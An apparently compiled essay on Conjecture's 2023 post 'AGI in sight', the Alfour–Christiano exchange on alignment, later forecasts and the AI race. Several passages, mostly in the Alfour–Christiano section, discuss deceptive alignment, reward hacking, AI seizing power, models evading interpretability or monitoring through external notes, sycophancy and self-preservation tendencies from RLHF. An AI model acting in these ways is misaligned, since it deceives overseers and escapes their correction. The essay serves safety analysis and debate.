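# "AGI in sight: our look at the game board": the 2023 Conjecture post, its argument and what followed from it

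## The post, its authors and the situation in February 2023

*AGI in sight* (2023) is a short essay on the dangers of advanced AI by Andrea Miotti and Gabriel Alfour, who both worked at Conjecture, an AI company in London. They argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can, was coming soon, that nobody knew how to make it safe, and that the companies building it were racing each other. The subtitle is "our look at the game board", and the essay opens with the claim that humans are in the "end-game for AGI" and are losing.

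Conjecture published the essay on its website on 18 February 2023. Miotti and Alfour also posted it on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, and on LessWrong, where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. On LessWrong, *AGI in sight* received 227 points and 135 comments, more of both than any post from the two days before it.

### Conjecture and the two authors

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour started Conjecture in the spring of 2022. Conjecture (2022) said in its April launch announcement, *We Are Conjecture*, that it aimed to scale up research on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Most of the founders and early staff came from EleutherAI. Pablo, who created the EA Forum's entry on Conjecture, describes EleutherAI as a volunteer collective that built large language models (the kind of AI behind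 chatbots, trained to continue text) and released them openly.

Conjecture's founders set it up as a for-profit company because they reasoned that a business with products on the market could raise money quickly and choose investors who supported its mission. They kept complete control of the company. Its backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022.

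By then the founders were disappointed with their results. In a retrospective on its first eight months, Conjecture (2022) admitted that most of its work had "not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem". It was setting up a separate product arm, Lemma Labs, while promising not to build models beyond the state of the art. In March the founders had dismissed coordination between AI labs as intractable, but by November they were working on it directly, partly because other alignment groups were more willing to cooperate than expected. A public essay about the state of the race fits that change of plan better than it fits the technical research programme the company began with.

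Miotti's background was closer to coordination than Alfour's. According to his profile on The Org, Miotti joined Conjecture in June 2022 from a Brussels consultancy, where he had worked on technology policy. The think tank ITIF listed him as Conjecture's Head of AI Policy and Governance for a discussion that September of how the EU should regulate general-purpose AI. He later founded the campaign group ControlAI and is its chief executive. Alfour was a programmer and company founder who in 2020 had set up Marigold, a team that develops upgrades to the Tezos blockchain. Neither man had a long record in alignment research. They wrote in the essay that they were not "core" members of the community and that readers should treat what they wrote as biased because they worked at Conjecture.

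### The weeks around the post

ChatGPT was less than three months old when the post came out. Anderljung and Korinek (2024), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, write that its launch in November 2022 surprised the world and set off tremendous investment. The Ditchley Foundation's *AI and creative destruction* (2023) reports on a conference that began five days after the post was published. In it, the foundation's director picked February 2023 as the moment when progress in language models "burst into the consciousness of wider society".

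While the post was being written, Microsoft added a new OpenAI model to its Bing search engine and connected the model to the internet. Miotti and Alfour added a line guessing that it might be GPT-4. The new chatbot had already caused alarm on LessWrong. A post of 17 February was titled "Bing chat is the AI fire alarm", and another user admitted to being scared of posting negative opinions about Bing's AI.

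So the essay reached people who were already frightened, and this probably helped it to spread. It would be a mistake to read it as a reaction to Bing, though. In the launch announcement of April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT, the founders of Conjecture had already written that they "default to short timelines". (Timelines, in this field, are estimates of how long it will be until AGI exists.)

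### What Miotti and Alfour wrote

Much of the essay's case about safety depends on two technical terms. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the method that turned raw language models into usable chatbots. Usually, people compare or score a model's answers, a second model is trained to predict those judgements, and the first model is then trained to give answers that the second scores highly. This trains the model to give answers people approve of, which makes it truthful or safe only to the extent that people can tell whether its answers are.

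Interpretability is research into how a model's internal workings produce its outputs. It is needed because nobody writes the rules that a neural network follows. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the network produces the right outputs, but it doesn't show what each number does. At its launch, Conjecture hoped, for example, to find where a language model holds a particular fact and edit it, or to train one model to describe what the neurons of another respond to. Its early results were modest. The team proposed that geometric regions called polytopes might be a better unit of analysis than single neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things, but in its retrospective Conjecture rated the practical use of this finding as negligible.

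In *AGI in sight*, a six-minute read, Miotti and Alfour put a "significant probability" on AGI arriving in less than five years. They could think of no remaining obstacle that would last more than six months once companies tried to remove it. On safety, they wrote that no one could make language models reliably truthful, explain how large models reach their decisions or predict what the next model would be able to do, and that RLHF had "not worked well so far". They named Adept, DeepMind and OpenAI as companies racing for AGI and listed the excuses they had heard for not slowing down. They advised readers to question people at such companies about their plans for alignment and to pass on the answers. Full alignment seemed out of reach to them for now, but they saw promise in narrower problems such as "boundedness", Conjecture's word for guaranteed limits on what an AI system can do. In a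 disclaimer at the end, they acknowledged that the essay does not go deeply into their reasons for these views.

Miotti and Alfour never defined AGI in *AGI in sight*. They wrote that general AIs already existed but were too weak to count as "True AGIs". In response, a commenter on the LessWrong copy asked what would make an AGI a true one, since existing language models already qualified under the broadest definition.

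The disclaimer also lists four points on which they expected readers to disagree. Two are unusual enough to need an argument. One is that monitoring advanced systems will not be straightforward, because much of their thinking will take place outside them as they interact with the world. The other is that, for the same reason, even perfect interpretability would not be enough. The essay does not argue for either, though Alfour had made an argument two months earlier in a conversation with Paul Christiano.

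### The reasoning left out: Alfour and Christiano on why alignment is hard

Christiano was one of the four researchers whose writings Miotti and Alfour recommended at the end of the essay. He had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI before moving to the Alignment Research Center (Filan, 2021). He and Alfour talked on Slack on 11 December 2022, with Miotti moderating lightly. The conversation was part of a series Conjecture ran to "surface positions and disagreements" and make them public (Miotti, 2023, *2022 Conjecture AI Discussions*). In *Shah (DeepMind) and Leahy (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes*, from the same month, Leahy, debating Rohin Shah of DeepMind, defended the related worry that capabilities would jump and behaviour would diverge far from what anyone was aiming at.

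Alfour first argued that concepts such as "intelligence" and "alignment" are too big to study whole, and that people are bad at breaking abstract concepts into smaller parts without plenty of quantitative feedback. In his view, they are also bad at creating that feedback and at agreeing with one another without it. He drew comparisons with psychology, sociology and philosophy. He thought the practical danger was that researchers would fail to foresee "phase shifts", points at which a system starts to represent knowledge or values in a qualitatively different way, so that methods built for the old way stop working.

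Christiano disagreed that feedback was so scarce. In reward hacking, a system earns a high score in ways its makers didn't intend. He thought researchers could almost certainly produce this in the laboratory ahead of time and test remedies well enough to expect them to carry over to the case that matters, an AI taking power to secure its reward. In deceptive alignment, a model behaves well in training so that it can pursue other aims later. He put the chance of studying this in the same way at more than 50 per cent, if the problem arises at all. He added that most serious proposals contain their own tests. If a proposal depends on understanding a model's internals, researchers can try it on today's harmless models. If it depends on a model being unable to tell a test from real use, they can check whether current models can tell.

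This is a good answer to the claim that alignment is like philosophy, but a weaker one to the pessimism behind it. "More than 50 per cent" allows for a large chance that the most dangerous failure never appears in a laboratory. Christiano granted that deceptive alignment might not appear there, and that its nature might make it impossible to study in the field. He also pointed out that laboratory results could mislead. If developers use RLHF with human raters to reduce the risk of a takeover, the method may work until systems surpass the raters and fail only then. An experiment with artificially weak overseers would miss this, because language models have already absorbed so much human-level judgement from their training text.

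Alfour's second argument was that interpretability tools may miss part of how a model works once it leaves the laboratory. There, it will have tools and somewhere to keep notes, perhaps on the open internet. It may come to store information and make decisions partly through those notes, which a tool that inspects only the network would miss. This could happen without anyone planning it, because a system might rely on one feature of its surroundings during training and find a better one once in use, without anyone noticing. Alfour also described how developers could cause the same problem through training. They might find the pattern inside a network that represents an unwanted concept, train against it, and end up with a network that represents the concept in a form they can no longer read.

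Christiano replied that researchers can test the second route as soon as they have the tools, by training against them and watching what happens. He also thought it more likely than not that developers would avoid such methods. On the general point, he argued that models change how they represent information all the time, so if that is the danger, there are plenty of cases to study. If Alfour meant one special change that arrives together with catastrophe, Christiano asked why it would arrive then. Alfour answered that he expected such a change to cause the catastrophe and to come too late to leave time for study, but he did not explain what would delay it.

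The same disagreement came up again over supervision. Christiano sketched a simple scheme in which people, helped by AI assistants, judge a sample of an AI's decisions. They judge well enough that the AI can expect a low reward for any action it knows people would reject on reflection. Alfour gave a counterexample in which the supervisors can evaluate plans up to one day ahead, and the AI then gains the ability to plan years ahead. It proposes a long plan that ends in disaster, and the supervisors approve it because they cannot see that far.

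Christiano thought the counterexample skipped the only step that mattered, how the planner gained its new ability. In his scheme, the planner and supervisor are two outputs of one network and learn from the same data. The planner is rewarded for proposing good plans, and the supervisor for answering questions about plans accurately. If the planner proposes using a calculator, the supervisor helps to judge beforehand whether that is wise, and afterwards both have the result. Whatever teaches the planner to look years ahead should therefore teach the supervisor too. Alfour suggested that the planner might go online, try ten techniques and find that the tenth works, but in this design the supervisor would learn from that experience as well. Christiano did think the network might understand something when it plans and fail to use that understanding when it answers questions, and this problem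 was the subject of his own research.

Alfour then turned to the argument he seems to have cared about most. Even if the scheme works and the planner is safe, the planner still acts through tools, other programs and perhaps successors that it builds. Gradually, the thinking comes to be done by a larger system of which the planner is one part. No one has aligned that system, and the planner may contain no representation of what the system is doing. Alfour compared this to human history, in which people came to optimise for things further and further from what went before as they gained language, then writing, then computers and markets.

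Christiano called this passing the buck. If a first AI is hard to align because it will build or join a second one that is hard to align, one must still explain why the second is hard, and pointing to a third only postpones the explanation. The historical comparison did not persuade him either. Before writing was invented, someone worried about its effect on human values could fairly have been told that later generations would have a long time to deal with it. Machine learning speeds everything up, he argued, including the solution. To justify Alfour's level of pessimism, one would have to show that AI systems will change quickly in ways they are trying to avoid, without getting similarly better at preventing those changes. Alfour agreed that he had to show this and said his argument had been heading there.

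He never got there, because half an hour was left and they spent most of it on how far companies would slow down and pay for safety, about which Alfour was again more pessimistic. Christiano had meanwhile conceded more than his tone suggests. He accepted that a model given a workspace as simple as pencil and paper could do kinds of thinking that don't occur inside the model itself, and that such a system could deliberately disempower everyone without the model internally representing this. He also agreed that RLHF and interpretability, two of the field's main tools, don't help with that risk. But he disputed that people had to solve it now, because he expected the AI systems that existed when the problem arose to be better placed to handle it, provided that people had aligned those systems first.

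## The claims that AGI is near and safety unsolved

Miotti and Alfour's deadline falls on 18 February 2028, five years after the essay. They never put a figure on their "significant probability". If they meant something like 30 per cent, reaching that date without AGI would barely count against them. The forecast is even harder to judge because the essay doesn't define AGI. One commenter on LessWrong defended the essay with a definition familiar on the site, a machine that behaves intelligently over many domains. Another replied that ChatGPT arguably met that definition already, in which case the forecast had little content. A third reserved the term for an AI that could go on to develop far-future technology without significant human help, which no AI had done by December 2026.

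Many readers who gave their own dates also expected AGI fairly soon. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, expected it in about four years. Others estimated eight or nine years, ten, or twenty, and one was sure that AGI would appear by 2025. They disagreed more sharply about the evidence than about the dates.

### The evidence in 2023

Miotti and Alfour listed the field's gains over the previous few years. These included agents that learn to play video games (Agent57, Dreamer V3) or handle many kinds of task with one network (Gato). They also included robots and models that draw pictures from a description, transcribe speech or match images to captions (Stable Diffusion, Whisper, CLIP). The last item was "AIs that are superhuman at just about any task" for which people bother to define a benchmark, or standard test.

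That last item was false in 2023, and several commenters objected to it. One pointed out that researchers choose benchmarks they think AI has a chance of doing well on, and that employers still paid people to do plenty of work that would be easy to score. Another asked why Google Translate was still so imperfect. Other readers answered that Google was saving money by running smaller models than its best, but none could point to a flawless translator.

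Robotics was also a weak example. The essay at first cited only Boston Dynamics, and a later version added three research systems that a reader had suggested on Twitter. A commenter who broadly agreed with the essay wrote that machines were much further from matching humans at motor control than at writing. Some readers thought this mattered because robots have to be reliable or they break things, so the lack of good robots suggested that something fundamental was missing. Others feared an AI's reasoning and planning, which need no body, and thought people were using clumsy robots as an excuse to dismiss the danger.

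### Six months per obstacle

Miotti and Alfour's boldest claim was that they knew of no obstacle to AGI likely to take more than six months of serious effort to overcome. A commenter who expected AGI in eight or nine years called this "absurdly far off the mark" and gave three counterexamples. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, took at least a year and a half to reach professional standard. DeepMind worked on AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, for at least three years before publishing the mature version. OpenAI Five took at least two and a half years to play a restricted form of the video game Dota at about a professional level.

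All three teams were large, well funded and focused, and they worked on narrow problems that suited the methods of the time. The commenter granted that hardware had since improved and that no company had put its whole staff on any of these projects. Those points don't justify cutting three years to six months, particularly for problems less well defined than a board game. On the EA Forum, another reader doubted that even a third of the researchers and engineers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would sign the statement.

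The claim that no known obstacle to AGI would take more than six months to overcome is also hard to reconcile with the essay's section on safety, where Miotti and Alfour wrote that nobody knew how to make language models truthful at scale. Companies selling chatbots had a strong commercial reason to fix that. If that would take them more than six months, then either Miotti and Alfour did know of such an obstacle, or they thought an AI could make things up constantly and still count as AGI. The second position is possible, since an AI can be both capable and dishonest, but it is hard to see how such a system would do most intellectual work.

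### Keeping the obstacles secret

Miotti and Alfour invited readers who did see a major obstacle to AGI to say so in the comments, but asked them not to say what it was. One commenter defended this request: "If you're wrong, why talk? If you're right, you're accelerating the end." Another guessed that the reasoning was that each developer knows about some of the obstacles and works on those first, so a shared list would let everyone work on all of them at once. Someone objected that developers would run into the obstacles anyway. The reply was that people often don't recognise what they keep running into, and that stating a problem well can be a large part of solving it.

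The request meant that nobody could check the claim on LessWrong, where Miotti and Alfour had made it. One commenter called the request unhealthy, since the same essay told readers to ask questions and not to trust blindly. Another wanted a trusted, closed group in which people could speak freely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the four researchers whose work the essay recommends, answered that LessWrong "is not a closed community" and that anyone in the world can read it. Kokotajlo tried to get round the problem by asking people to message him their obstacles privately. He said he would love to be wrong about his timelines, and promised never to use what he learned to make AI more capable. Someone else proposed that people keep the obstacles to themselves but say how much time each would add, which would have given others at least a number to check. That commenter put the total at about three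 years.

Carl Feynman, who had worked on AI on and off since 1979, later revealed one of the secrets. He had agreed that timelines were short but knew of one obstacle that he couldn't see how to solve soon. He explained that this was what Jeffrey Ladish called the "agency overhang" in a post of that name. Roughly, language models contained a great deal of knowledge but could do little when left to act on their own. Feynman saw no point in staying quiet because Ladish had already described the problem at length.

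### Where the forecast stood in late 2026

Feynman's obstacle is a fair test of the six-month claim because METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures something close to it. METR gives models tasks that skilled people have also done. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long it takes those people, that the model completes half the time. Companies were already working on the problem when the essay appeared, and Miotti and Alfour had quoted Adept's plan to train a network to use every software tool in the world. GPT-4, released a month after the essay, had a horizon of about four minutes, and so did Claude 3 Opus, released a year later, so a year of work had brought almost no improvement on this measure.

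AI models later overcame this obstacle well within the five years, though three years was a much better guess than six months. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that several measures of AI ability began to rise faster at about the time companies released the first reasoning models, in 2024. These models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. By early 2026, METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

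METR's estimate of the doubling time, which is how long the best models' time horizon takes to double, appears more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. METR treats the average time of the people who succeeded at a task as if it were exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in those times included and failed human attempts counted. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size would change a 12-hour horizon to about 5 or 28 hours. The trend could still be biased because METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test.

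Whether this amounts to AGI depends mostly on how well models do work that is hard to score. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. METR therefore added tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the report, was not surprised that they fell short on open-ended tasks.

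Reliability is another gap. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 drops to about one hour if the model has to succeed 80 per cent of the time instead of 50. The sceptical *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists reliability as one of six obstacles, along with hierarchical planning, continual learning (learning after training has ended), learning from video, data efficiency and generalisation. It also claims that language models have made no progress on any of the six. That is hard to reconcile with models finishing software tasks longer than a working day, which they could hardly do without some planning. The list itself is more defensible, although even continual learning may not need a new idea. One LessWrong commenter has suggested that AI systems could pick up skills as they need them by training themselves as developers now train them.

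There is also some evidence of a feedback loop. In 2023, a commenter who agreed with the essay that AI was advancing quickly wondered whether self-improving AI was on the horizon, and said such a loop would be more worrying. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up research at the company. According to Newsroom America, METR concluded AI might be doubling the pace of progress there. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Researchers at both organisations were also very unsure how to interpret that evidence.

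With fourteen months left, the forecast looks much better than it did in 2023. It also looks better than the argument Miotti and Alfour gave for it. The benchmark claim is still false, at least for tasks that need judgement.

### RLHF and truthfulness

Christiano largely shared the essay's worry about safety, but he was its most detailed critic on that subject. The essay linked to three sources for its claim that RLHF and similar training had "not worked well so far", and Christiano argued that none of them supported it.

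One of the three, *Mysteries of mode collapse*, says that RLHF narrows the range of answers a model gives. Christiano didn't see what this had to do with the claim or why it was bad, and had asked under that post without getting an answer. Another, Anthropic's *Discovering language model behaviors with model-written evaluations*, shows that RLHF gives a model a systematically different personality from the one it had before. He thought it took some big leaps to treat this as harmful in itself. He described the last, *Compendium of problems with RLHF*, as mostly linking to the same two failures and then discussing theoretical limits.

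Christiano also thought that Miotti and Alfour had picked the wrong faults when they complained that models were unhelpful, untruthful and inconsistent. In his view, models had these faults mostly because they were not yet good at predicting which answers people would rate highly, and they were quickly improving. These were not the failures that most people in the field worried about, and he found it misleading to say that theorists had predicted them.

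He did think RLHF "obviously inadequate" for really powerful models, because it can't restrain a deceptively aligned model and because human raters will eventually be unable to understand what a proposed action would lead to. He also found it very plausible that language models would pose catastrophic risks even before they transformed the economy. He complained that the essay didn't address those concerns, or the evidence on how severe the problem was and how well existing remedies might work.

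Christiano was right about the citations, but the *Compendium* contained better material than either side used. It agrees with him about the everyday faults, which seem to come from poor capabilities and may disappear as models grow. It also acknowledges RLHF's strengths. In one experiment, a simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 human judgements, and did it more elegantly than when trained with a scoring rule that the researchers had spent two hours writing by hand. But the *Compendium* also lists problems that come from the incentive RLHF creates. Larger models trained with RLHF seemed to show more sycophancy, meaning insincere agreement with the user, and to express a wish to preserve themselves. Both findings come from the Anthropic study that Christiano had dismissed.

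Christiano's explanation doesn't fit sycophancy well. A model that flatters people has predicted their ratings well, so making it more capable won't obviously stop the flattery. Nor will it obviously make the model truthful where raters can't tell a true answer from a convincing one. More capable models should make fewer plain mistakes, as Christiano expected, but they may also get better at giving answers that only sound right. Miotti and Alfour didn't make this argument, which grows stronger as models become more capable and leads to the same worry about raters that Christiano raised himself.

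Some readers thought RLHF had visibly worked. One on the EA Forum noted that ChatGPT behaved much better than Bing's chatbot and guessed that Microsoft might not have used RLHF. The reader added that Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, didn't expect the method to scale.

### Interpretability and prediction

Few people disputed the claim that nobody understood how large models reach their decisions. A reader of Conjecture's next proposal illustrated the state of the art with the one interpretability result they had studied closely. It explained how a model learns from examples in its prompt, but clearly matched only single-layer linear models, which are nothing like a working chatbot.

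Miotti and Alfour also wrote that no one could predict what AI systems would be able to do. They argued that nobody had foreseen GPT-3's abilities and that users were still finding new ones more than two years later. A commenter on the EA Forum thought this was too strong, because forecasters such as Ajeya Cotra and the research group Epoch were trying to make such predictions, and their efforts weren't worthless.

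Cotra's record since then suggests that both had a point. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, she guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80 per cent chance that it would stay below about 40 hours. By March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts for software already felt much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had come out since January. METR estimated that model's horizon at 12 hours, but the estimate was very rough, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of tasks hard enough to tell the best models apart.

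Forecasters can now extrapolate a trend in task length, so progress is more predictable than Miotti and Alfour allowed. But the trend can't be used to predict which abilities the next model will have, which matters more for safety. A developer who expects task length to double by spring still doesn't know whether the new model will be able to deceive its testers.

### Boundedness and Cognitive Emulation

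Conjecture's answer to this uncertainty was to build bounded systems, whose guaranteed limits would keep them from doing much damage even if they didn't share human values. Miotti and Alfour only mentioned the idea, but a week later Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) proposed building "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs".

Conjecture uses the word "Magic" for computation that works though nobody knows how, which includes most of modern machine learning and much of human intuition. Developers usually make an AI more capable by adding more Magic. Cognitive Emulation would instead build a system from simpler parts, each performing a reasoning step that a person might take, so that it would be good at chess "for the same reasons humans are good at chess". This does not mean simulating a brain, and a part can be a neural network or ordinary code as long as it does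 what the human step would do and has no hidden side effects. Where some Magic is unavoidable, developers would mark it, much as programmers using the language Rust must label any code that lacks its usual safety guarantees.

The proposal's test is that an organisation's behaviour should hardly change if it replaced some of its people with these systems. Laws and institutions would keep working, because they assume that everyone has roughly human abilities, and the systems could meanwhile help to solve alignment for stronger AI. Conjecture admitted that this was a slower way to AGI and that a malicious or careless user could still cause a disaster. It shared few technical details because other companies were racing.

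Readers had trouble judging the plan without its details. One called it a list of desirable properties that didn't explain how to achieve them, and another asked for a single concrete line of research. A commenter also objected to Conjecture's faith in human-like systems, writing that people don't know how to build a corporation whose leaders behave safely, so copying human abilities into software guarantees less than it seems to. I would have no further objection if the parts were as transparent as Conjecture hoped, but nobody outside the company could tell whether they were.

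Whether such a system could compete was a harder question. One commenter thought Conjecture had started years too late to build a rival to deep learning from scratch. Another replied that a private project to sequence the human genome, using a different technique, had finished at about the same time as a public one that started nearly seven years earlier. Nothing comparable has happened with Cognitive Emulation. Conjecture's website presents it as a way to automate business workflows with models trained for specific, predictable tasks, and contrasts it with a "risky 'default' path" of training a model for maximum generality and then building agents on top of it. METR's rising time horizons measure progress on that path. If bounded systems can't keep up, they reduce the danger only where something restrains the development of general ones, and one reader asked in 2023 whether Conjecture was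 counting on lawmakers to ban general systems.

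## The race and the case for slowing it

Miotti and Alfour called the competition between AI companies the "worst game of chicken ever". In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses, but if neither swerves, both crash. Similarly, each AI company has a reason to hurry while its rivals are hurrying, even if all of them would rather go slower. The AI race is worse than chicken because a company that stops alone, unlike a driver who swerves, is still not safe. It gives up its position and still has to live with whatever its rivals build.

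As evidence, Miotti and Alfour quoted the companies' own descriptions of their aims. Adept called teaching a network to use software the "most practical and safest path to general intelligence". DeepMind's mission was to "solve intelligence". OpenAI meant to build safe and beneficial AGI itself, but would also count its mission as fulfilled if its work helped others do the same. Miotti and Alfour granted that OpenAI's statement put more weight on safety, but they blamed the company for doing much to start the race with GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

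These quotations show that the three companies wanted AGI, but not that any of them was speeding up because of the others. A LessWrong commenter gave a better example, saying that Google had "essentially panicked" when ChatGPT came out. Stronger evidence came in July 2026, when 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. It says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

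Conjecture's leaders soon gave a different explanation. In June 2023 they wrote that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, "because they want to", and not because investors or the market forced them. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, also from 2023, said much the same of OpenAI, and gave as one of two reasons that superintelligence would lead to a much better world. This explanation and the earlier one are probably both partly true, but they call for different remedies. A company that hurries only because of its rivals should welcome a binding agreement, while one that wants superintelligence for its own sake will probably resist it.

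### The arguments for racing

Miotti and Alfour listed eight arguments against slowing down that they had heard many times. They did not answer these arguments, and said only that far more people had an interest in defending the race than in slowing it.

The simplest argument for racing was that AGI safety is not a big problem, so companies should improve the technology as fast as possible for everyone's benefit. The claim about safety now looks weak. By September 2026 even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was warning that companies lacked adequate safeguards to control the most capable systems, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). The claim that speed would benefit everyone is harder to answer. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants a slower pace, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) he also wrote that AI could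 cure most major diseases in five to ten years. If so, many people would die in each year of delay who could have been saved, and anyone who proposes a delay has to show that it would make a disaster much less likely.

One argument for racing was that stronger AI could help with safety research, so companies should race now and do the safety work later. The best reply is that the same AI also speeds up work on still stronger AI, so safety researchers gain no advantage unless someone slows that work. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls the companies' plans for such help "nebulous" in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). Even with AI's help, he doesn't think anyone is a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. AI may still become useful for safety research, but that would be a reason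 to slow down at that point and use it.

The other argument was that an early AGI would give its makers longer to study it before anyone else had one. It is weaker, because the winner of a close race gets little time. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* puts the gap between the leading US companies at rarely more than a few months (Amodei, 2026).

Another argument was that an authoritarian country might build AGI first. One LessWrong commenter found this the most plausible argument, noting that the West had tried hard to stop North Korea's missiles and Russia's invasion of Ukraine and had failed. Amodei gives the same reason for rejecting a pause. The strongest reply is that if nobody can control the AI, it doesn't matter who built it. That won't persuade someone like Amodei, who thinks careful developers can build AI safely and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

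A more practical reply is that a country with a lead can use some of it to slow down. Another commenter thought that regulating American companies might gain a few years, and that China would be easier to persuade if America weren't moving at full speed. By 2026 the lead was smaller, and Amodei put it at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing the race. His plan takes the argument about China seriously, but most of its benefit depends on a deal that may not be possible.

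Some people worried instead that a less careful company would build powerful AI first. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a LessWrong user called RogerDearnaley supposed that things have about an 80 per cent chance of going right if your company builds it quickly, and only 60 per cent if a rival does. Stopping alone is then a bad bet. That reasoning is sound, but every company that considers itself the most careful can reason the same way, and then none of them stops. It is also a poor argument for racing, because it leaves out the possibility of everyone slowing down. If that raised the chance to 90 per cent, all the companies should prefer it.

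An odder argument was that companies should perhaps not slow down, because a big accident would eventually make the public and policymakers take AGI safety seriously. A commenter similarly defended letting weak models cause minor harm online so that regulators would act before stronger ones arrived. But nobody can ensure that an accident is bad enough to persuade people and mild enough to survive. In 2022, Alfour had doubted that useful warnings would come, because he expected an AI to misbehave in the real world only once it was powerful enough to succeed. Christiano expected warnings and thought they would convince the main companies. OpenAI's decision in 2026 to stop some of its training after its models misbehaved supports Christiano's view. Companies that go slowly also have accidents, though, and have more time to react to them.

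The argument about computing power has some merit, because an AGI that arrives early will have fewer chips to use to improve itself or take over the world than one that arrives ten years later. But competition is one reason companies buy so many chips, so they might buy fewer if the race slowed. If they stop training but keep buying chips, whoever resumes training will be able to move faster than before. A long slowdown would have to limit chips as well to prevent this.

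### Whether policymakers can slow AI down

The remaining argument was that policymakers are clueless about AI and would fail, so engineers should decide where the technology goes. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* evidently disagree about who should decide, since they asked the government for help. It is less clear whether governments can decide well.

In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order on AI. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the order created the basis for a workable system but failed to make it mandatory. J. Benton Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objected that the order relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking. Within days, the government ordered a halt to foreign use of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic withdrew them until July. Hendrix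 (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, took this as further evidence that companies needed more stable rules. By October the United States had what amounted to a licensing system for AI models, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, but the administration had not published the framework, so even which models the system covered was unclear.

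So policymakers can delay a powerful model at short notice, though clumsily. That disproves the claim that slowing down is impossible, but it does little to answer Miotti and Alfour's complaint that there was "literally no regulation whatsoever to slow down AGI development". The known American controls apply to releasing a model or letting foreigners use it. A company can still train a stronger model and use it for its own research. Amodei has proposed a law that would also let the government block training and internal use. Lifland supports giving the government that power, although he expects disputed judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is immature.

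### The advice to question people

Miotti and Alfour offered no policy for slowing the race. They advised readers to ask people whether they favoured racing towards AGI and why, what their employer was doing to speed up or slow down the race, and what plans they and their employer had for alignment. If people didn't know, readers should ask whether they had asked their boss. Readers should then share the answers on Twitter or through their "whisper networks". Miotti and Alfour called this gossip prosocial, because silence benefits people who tell each audience what it wants to hear, and warned against mistaking a likeable person for one with a plan.

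A commenter on the EA Forum called these recommendations "really bad epistemics". The commenter thought good arguments for short timelines existed, but that Miotti and Alfour hadn't made them and were telling people "to panic and gossip". Someone on LessWrong feared that people with mixed views would have to renounce every possible benefit of faster AGI to prove their loyalty, or be seen as evil engineers who didn't care about safety.

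The questions are reasonable, because a company building something it considers dangerous ought to be able to describe its plan for making it safe. The whisper networks are the weak part, because the person quoted can't correct a rumour and nobody else can check it. Conjecture's leaders later suggested something better, a standard questionnaire that every AI organisation would answer.

Another LessWrong commenter asked how anyone could slow AI down. The commenter could see no way except regulation, which would have to be global because other countries would bypass one country's rules. Preparing for AGI therefore seemed wiser to this commenter. Miotti and Alfour did not answer this in the essay.

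### Conjecture's own part in the race

Miotti and Alfour admitted that readers could see Conjecture as a competitor of the companies they criticised. They said that this, along with norms of niceness and people's expectations of privacy, kept them from saying more. Readers therefore had to take on trust their claim that things were "worse than what is described in the post".

Four months later, a pseudonymous group questioned whether Conjecture deserved it. Omega (2023), in *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, judged Conjecture's research poor and argued that Leahy had sped up the race through EleutherAI. Stability AI's founder had recruited much of his first team from EleutherAI, and his company had raised $100 million and released most of its work openly. Omega also accused Leahy of telling funders and officials what they wanted to hear, but gave no details because its sources wanted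 confidentiality, so outsiders couldn't judge the charge.

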